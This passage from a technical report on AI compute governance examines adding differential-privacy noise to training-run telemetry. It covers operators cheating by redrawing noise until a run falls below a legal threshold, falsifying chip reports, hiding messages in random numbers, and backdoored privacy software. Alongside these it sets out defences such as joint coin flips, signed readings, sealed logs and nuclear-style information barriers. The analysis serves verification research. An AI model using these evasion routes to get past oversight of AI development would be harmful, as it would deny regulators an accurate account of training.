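| 35% and 36% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 35% and 45% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 35% and 55% | 6.1 | 86% |
| 35% and 70% | 16 | 94% |
| 20% and 60% | 81 | 99% |

The rival can tell a badly run cluster from an excellent one but not a good one from a slightly better one. If the true figure is 35% and the rival is choosing between 35% and 45%, half of all reports will leave it 73% confident of the right answer, and 18% will leave it 73% confident of the wrong one.

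The same distribution determines the verifier's uncertainty. The draw lies within 0.75 of zero 95% of the time, and e^0.75 is about 2.1, so the verifier knows the true total to within a factor of 2.1 with 95% confidence. For a report of 1.19 × 10²⁶, the 95% range is 5.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the verifier flags every report above the threshold, the error rates depend only on the ratio of the true total to the threshold. The verifier flags a run at a fraction f of the threshold with probability f⁴ ÷ 2, and misses a run at m times the threshold with probability 1 ÷ (2m⁴).

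| True total, as a multiple of the threshold | Chance that the verifier flags it |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.2% |
| ½ | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

The method falsely flags a run at half the threshold 3% of the time and misses a run at twice the threshold 3% of the time. The example run, which ended 0.2% below 10²⁶, has about a 50% chance of being flagged. The method easily separates totals a factor of ten apart, such as the European and Californian thresholds. A run of 10²⁶ operations would appear to be below 10²⁵ only once in 20,000 cases.

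A verifier more concerned about missed runs than false alarms could flag every report above half the threshold. It would miss 3% of runs exactly at the threshold, but it would also flag half of all runs at half the threshold. The operator could instead add less noise. With a noise scale of 0.05, the verifier would know the total to within 16%, but a rival could become 99% sure whether utilisation was 35% or 45%.

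The median reported total equals the true total, but the mean is 6.7% higher because upward errors are larger than downward ones when measured in operations. This bias hardly matters for one run, but a verifier that adds up reports from many sites should multiply the sum by 0.94 to correct for it.

For the example cluster, the verifier learns little from the noisy report. A verifier who knows only the chips and the dates, and assumes that utilisation lies between 20% and 60%, can already place the total between 5.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is a narrower range than the report gives. The report is more useful when the verifier does not know how the operator divided its chips between training and other work, because the share used for one run could then be anywhere from none to all.

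### A second draw

The guarantee covers one draw of noise. If the operator reports the same run again with new noise, the largest likelihood ratio between 35% and 45% utilisation is squared, from 2.7 to 7.5, and a rival can become 88% sure which is correct instead of 73%. Each draw is equally likely to err upwards or downwards, so the errors partly cancel when the rival averages the logarithms of the two reports.

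| Independent draws for the same run | Largest ratio between 35% and 45% | Total known to within a factor of (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 1.25 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 1.07 |

The verifier gains accuracy as the operator loses protection. With two draws, a run at half the threshold gets a false flag only 0.7% of the time. The loss of protection is at least predictable, because the method satisfies the kind of inequality that Bai and colleagues require, and a collapse like that of the two-figure report cannot occur. Webb and colleagues use Gaussian noise, whose privacy parameter grows more slowly with repeated releases, so four equal releases double it instead of quadrupling it.

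Several noisy reports can cover the same secret even if nobody asks the same question twice. A regulator and a cloud provider may each receive a report with its own noise. An operator with ten sites at the same utilisation may report each one separately. Successive runs on the same cluster also reveal the same secret if utilisation barely changes between them. After four runs, a rival could become 98% sure whether utilisation was 35% or 45%. To give four runs together the same protection as a single report, the operator would need a noise scale of 1 for each, and the verifier would then know each total only to within a factor of 20.

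For a single run, the operator can draw the noise once, store the result and give every recipient the same number, as Windows PCs do with their stored bits. Reusing one draw for several runs is riskier because every total would carry the same noise factor, so the ratio between any two would still be exact. If the operator later published the true total for one model, anyone could calculate the factor and correct all the others.

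### Detailed logs alongside the total

Adding noise to the total does not protect the model's architecture if the operator also sends detailed logs. The noise changes only the total, so the logs' readings of power, memory and traffic would reveal as much as before.

The logs can also undo the protection of the total. If the logs include tensor-core activity from NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, a recipient can add it up over the run and estimate utilisation directly.

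The operator could multiply every reading in the logs by the same random factor as the total, so that the logs and the total agree. But the dips would keep their timing, and someone who knew one true value could work out the factor, as in Google's rescaled logs. Protecting the architecture would require separate noise, calibrated to how much the logs change when the design changes. A Pufferfish definition could specify which pairs of designs should be hard to tell apart, such as 60 layers and 80 layers, but it would also need a description of the readings each design produces in a large training run.

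## Who should blur the data, and can a dishonest operator exploit the blur?

The calculations so far assumed that whoever blurs the data starts from true readings and adds noise according to the rule. An operator whose run crossed a legal threshold has a reason to falsify the readings and break the noise rule, and how easily it could do so depends partly on where the blurring takes place.

### Four places to blur

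| Where the blurring happens | Who sees the raw readings | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's software | The operator | The operator, by inventing readings or choosing the noise |
| The chip | The operator | Anyone who can alter the chip's built-in software or copy its secret key |
| A neutral computer | The operator and the neutral computer | Whoever secretly controls the computer, or an operator that feeds it false readings |
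| The verifier | The operator and the verifier | The verifier, by keeping or sharing the readings, or an operator that sends false ones |

Blurring the data in the operator's own software is the cheapest option and keeps all raw readings inside the data centre, but the verifier has to trust the operator's readings, its arithmetic and the random draw that generates the noise.

If the chips blur their own readings, the operator can no longer easily choose the noise. But to hide what the whole cluster did during an hour, someone still has to sum the chips' readings and add noise to the total.

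A neutral computer can blur the data accurately. It would receive exact readings, draw the noise once and release one figure. The difficulty is building a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Someone could hide a flaw in the chip's design, silicon or packaging, and nobody can patch it afterwards.

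The verifier could also collect exact readings and blur them before passing them on. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects readings from customers' chips in this way. The blur then protects the operator from rivals and the public but not from the verifier. An operator might accept this from a regulator bound by confidentiality rules, but probably not from a rival state.

### Noise as an alibi

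Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher can distort a statistic and blame the noise, an excuse they call a "perfect alibi". Nobody can check the excuse, because revealing the noise would also reveal the exact figure.

Suppose an operator trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, and reports the total with the logarithmic noise described earlier, at a scale of 0.25. A single random draw of the noise brings the reported total below the threshold 1 time in 32. If the operator runs the random number generator itself, it can keep drawing until that happens, which takes a fraction of a second. The verifier then receives a number that honest noise could have produced. A run at four times the threshold would need about 512 draws on average.

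An exact total belongs in only one bin, so if the true figure ever comes out, a wrong bin proves that the operator misreported it. An error in a noisy figure doesn't prove misreporting, because the noise could have caused it.

Noise causes problems for honest operators too. The example run ended just below 10²⁶ operations, but the noisy report would put it above the threshold about half the time. Its operator could not show that the noise caused this without revealing the exact total. Biswas and Cormode mention that Alabama sued in 2021 over the use of differential privacy in US census data, citing the errors it introduced. They argue that the public will trust noisy statistics only if outsiders can confirm that the errors come from the noise alone.

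### False reports from a few chips

In the local model, each chip adds its own noise, and a few false reports can distort an average far more than they would an ordinary one. Falsifying the readings of 5% of the chips can shift an ordinary average by at most 5% of its range. Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that false reports from m out of n devices can shift a noisy average by roughly m/(εn), or 1/ε times as much, when ε is small.

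Noise makes each device's report almost independent of its true value. To recover the average, the collector has to magnify small differences between the reports, which also magnifies the effect of a deliberately chosen report.

For example, if a cluster reports through Microsoft's one-bit method with ε = 0.1, the collector's formula counts each 0 as minus 9.5 hours of use. An attacker could therefore make some chips send a 0 even when every chip in the cluster has been fully busy for an hour, and each of those chips would count as minus 9.5 hours instead of one.

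| ε | Drop in the reported busy time if 5% of reports are false | Share of false reports that halves the reported busy time |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 4.8% |

A chip that sent a 0 every hour for weeks would stand out, but if the attacker used different chips each hour, the reports would look like those of an honest cluster about half as busy. Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that no local method in which each device sends a single message can avoid this weakness. The damage is larger for questions with many possible answers, such as which word people type most.

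An operator that controls the software on all its chips doesn't need this trick, because it can falsify every report. The result matters when chips resist tampering and the operator can break into only some of them. If it broke into one chip in twenty, noise at ε = 0.1 would let it hide half of the cluster's work instead of a twentieth. Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend enforcing honest randomisation, for instance by making each device prove which software it runs, or by using cryptography that reproduces the central model without a trusted collector.

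False reports can also be hard to spot when the noise on each one looks normal. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes servers that each add noise from the correct distribution but coordinate their draws. Testing any one server reveals nothing wrong, but the errors in the sum no longer cancel as they should.

### Proving that the noise was fair

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Biswas and Cormode use such proofs to show that a publisher drew its noise honestly. They build the noise from coin flips, and adapted to an operator and a verifier, their method works like this:

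1. The operator flips many coins in secret and sends the verifier a commitment to each result. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The verifier cannot see inside, and the operator cannot change the contents.
2. The operator proves, without opening the envelopes, that each one contains a 0 or a 1.
3. The two sides flip a second set of coins together. For each coin, both commit to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the result. Neither side can steer it, so the coin is fair as long as one of them chose at random.
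4. Wherever the public coin shows a 1, the operator reverses its secret coin.
5. The operator adds the number of 1s to the exact total and sends the verifier the sum.
6. The verifier combines the envelopes mathematically and checks that they match the sum.

Suppose the exact total is 1,500 hours of the whole cluster, and the two sides use only eight coins.

| Coin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
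|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's secret coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final coins contain six 1s, so the operator reports 1,506. Eight fair coins give four 1s on average, so the verifier subtracts 4 and gets 1,502. It cannot work out that the error is 2 because it doesn't know the secret coins. If the operator had set all its secret coins to 0, hoping for a low figure, the final coins would have matched the public ones. Those are fair, so the operator would have lost its privacy without lowering the figure on average.

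Real protection needs far more coins. With 262,144 coins and a million inputs, Biswas and Cormode's calculations took about 19 seconds in total, not counting communication. Stronger protection takes more computation, because halving ε requires four times as many coins. Sun and He report that this method needs over half an hour to blur a single number at ε = 0.001. Their method, which uses a version of Laplace noise, produces proofs between 50 and 4 million times faster. Either method would be fast enough for one report at the end of a training run. Both add noise to a sum, so the logarithmic noise would also need a proof that the operator calculated the logarithm correctly.

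The operator sees the noise before it sends the result, so it could stop after an unfavorable draw and blame a crash. Biswas and Cormode point out that the other side would notice this immediately and discard the output. A verifier of training runs would need a stricter rule, such as treating a withheld report as above the threshold.

The public coins could also come from a beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use the beacon of the US standards agency NIST, which publishes 512 random bits a minute. Producing 262,144 coins at that rate would take 8.5 hours, although standard cryptography can stretch a short random number into a long sequence. A foreign government may not trust an American agency, but the two sides can combine several sources, and the result is random if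 any one source is.

Drawing the noise jointly also stops an operator from using it to smuggle out results of undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues warn that if one side controls the random numbers that leave a data centre, it can hide messages in them. For the same reason, they say rules should limit unverifiable data, including GPU temperatures and power supply readings.

The operator has reason to distrust noise software that someone else supplies. Sun and He showed in 2026 that an attacker can insert a backdoor that outsiders cannot detect into a differential-privacy program, then use it to weaken the protection as much as the attacker wants. If the verifier or a chip manufacturer wrote the program, the operator could not be sure that the total it produced was private.

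### Trusted readings

If the operator's total is false, the report is false even when the noise is fair. The proof shows only that the operator did the arithmetic correctly on the inputs in the envelopes. If the operator's software also supplied those inputs, they may be invented.

*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) addresses this with a signature on the raw reading. In one of its examples, a smart electricity meter signs its exact reading, and an app outside the meter adds the noise and proves that it started from the signed value. The energy company never sees the exact value, and the household cannot change it. The meter needs no privacy features, so existing designs would need little change.

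In their tests on smart-meter and location data, the device took less than two seconds to produce each report of 200 to 485 bytes, and the server took at most seven milliseconds to check it. If each of the 50,000 chips sent one report an hour, the server would need about six minutes to check each round, and the whole run would produce at most 38 gigabytes of reports. Reporting every second might not work, because each proof could take longer than a second.

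The chip would have to play the part of the meter. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a monitor needs before a verifier can trust NVML readings from an operator that controls its own hardware:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program must get the counter values from a source that the operator cannot alter. Otherwise, the operator's software can return forged values.
- **Signed data.** The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, so that nobody can swap in readings from a permitted workload. Each batch also needs a fresh random number, or the operator could replay old readings.
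- **A verified monitor.** The chip must check that the monitoring program is the agreed version. An operator could otherwise install one that labels all work as permitted.

If the chip also blurs the readings, it must check the program that draws the noise or calculates the averages in the same way.

Current chips don't meet these requirements. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed logging, and that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives telemetry some protection, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the chip's use, and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from its scope. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open research problem.

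The problem is milder when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider could blur the data for the verifier. But the provider would see the raw readings, and it would have a commercial interest in keeping a large customer out of trouble.

### Tests that don't rely on the counters

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn if it trusted neither the server nor the chip. They propose sending the chip puzzles and timing the answers, because a chip that is busy with other work takes longer to reply. They tested four kinds:

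- a search for a number that meets a random target, which keeps many parts of the chip busy at once;
- a long chain of calculations that the chip has to do one after another;
- large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same units as AI training;
- a memory test, in which the verifier stores random data in the chip's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that depends on it.

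If the operator has moved the random data off the chip to make room for other work, the reply to the memory test arrives late because the data takes longer to fetch. In one experiment with the search puzzle, running a small language model on the same chip delayed the answers, and a larger model delayed them more.

Monfared and colleagues call these tests heuristic indicators, not proofs. The tests show whether a chip has spare capacity, which could help a verifier check chips that the operator declares idle. They don't count operations, so they can't confirm the size of a run. The first three use considerable power if the verifier sends puzzles continuously. Frequent puzzles would also show how busy each chip is, which is part of what the operator wanted to blur.

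### Sealing the exact logs

Even when the readings are trustworthy, detectors are less accurate on some workloads that an operator has disguised. Nobody seems to have tested whether blurring makes this problem worse. It plausibly would, because long averages remove the second-to-second changes that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to separate training from inference. Averaging would not hide the energy used per token, which Rahman and Tajdari calculate is about three times as high for training as for inference. To use this clue, a verifier would have to know how many tokens the chips processed.

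An operator can avoid destroying this evidence by sealing the exact logs and blurring only what it releases. Cankaya and colleagues propose sealing records of the traffic in and out of a data centre with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Applied to telemetry, the method could work as follows:

1. Every hour, the operator adds a secret random number to each chip's log, calculates a hash and sends the hash to the verifier. Without the secret number, the verifier could try every plausible log until one matched.
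2. At the end of the run, the operator releases a blurred total or a yes-or-no answer.
3. Later, the verifier picks some chip-hours at random. The operator hands those logs to an auditor, who checks that they match the hashes.

With 32-byte hashes, the verifier would receive about 2.5 gigabytes over the 66-day run. The operator would have to keep the logs, about 5 terabytes at two bytes per reading, for as long as the agreement lasts.

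A small audit can catch large falsifications. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. To make a run at twice the threshold appear just below it, the operator has to hide half of the operations. If it marks half of the chip-hours as idle, five random samples have a 97% chance of including a false entry.

A matching hash shows only that the log has not changed since the operator sealed it. To check whether the log was accurate when it was sealed, an auditor needs something to compare it with. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they call such a facility "a tall order". Repeating training also requires the operator's code, data and a copy of the model, which are far more sensitive than the telemetry. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections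 can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

The samples can also reveal what the blurred total was meant to hide. All the chips do the same work, so a log of tensor-core activity from a single busy hour would give a good estimate of the operator's utilisation. The auditor must therefore be someone who won't pass the logs to the verifier. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the original data goes to a secure facility that the verifier trusts but cannot see inside.

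Such a facility could run a detector on the unblurred readings and release only the result, which would protect the operator's secrets without blurring the detector's input. If a suspicion arose later, the verifier could also check the exact record, which is impossible when the operator has kept only noisy figures. The agreement would have to treat missing logs as a violation, because otherwise an operator could discard them to hide what it had done.

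### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when trying to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead, because detailed radiation measurements could reveal the weapon's design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer checks the measurements against agreed criteria, such as whether the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

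The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a barrier together. The warhead's owner worries that the box might store or transmit what it measures, and the inspector worries that it might show green no matter what it is pointed at. To reassure both, they can design the box together, keep it simple and test it on known radioactive material. They can also make several identical copies and let the inspector pick one at random to use and another to take apart. The inspector cannot take home the copy that measured the warhead, since it may still hold secrets.

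Some of this carries over to AI chips. The two sides could jointly design a small computer that adds up signed readings, draws noise with joint coin flips and outputs one result. They could then pick copies at random to inspect. The operator could also watch everything the computer sends. Cankaya and colleagues do this by putting passive splitters on the optical fibre to the verifier, which give the operator a copy of every hash but no way to interfere.

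The chip case is harder for two reasons. First, a radiation detector measures the warhead itself, while NVML readings come from the chips under inspection, so the box could receive false data unless the chips sign it or the verifier has its own power meters on the cables. Those meters would be harder to fool, but energy alone gives the number of operations only to within a factor of two, even when the verifier knows the number format. Second, inspectors can remeasure a warhead in its container, but after a training run they have only its logs to check. The box would have to work throughout the 66 days, or the operator would have to seal trustworthy logs from the first hour.
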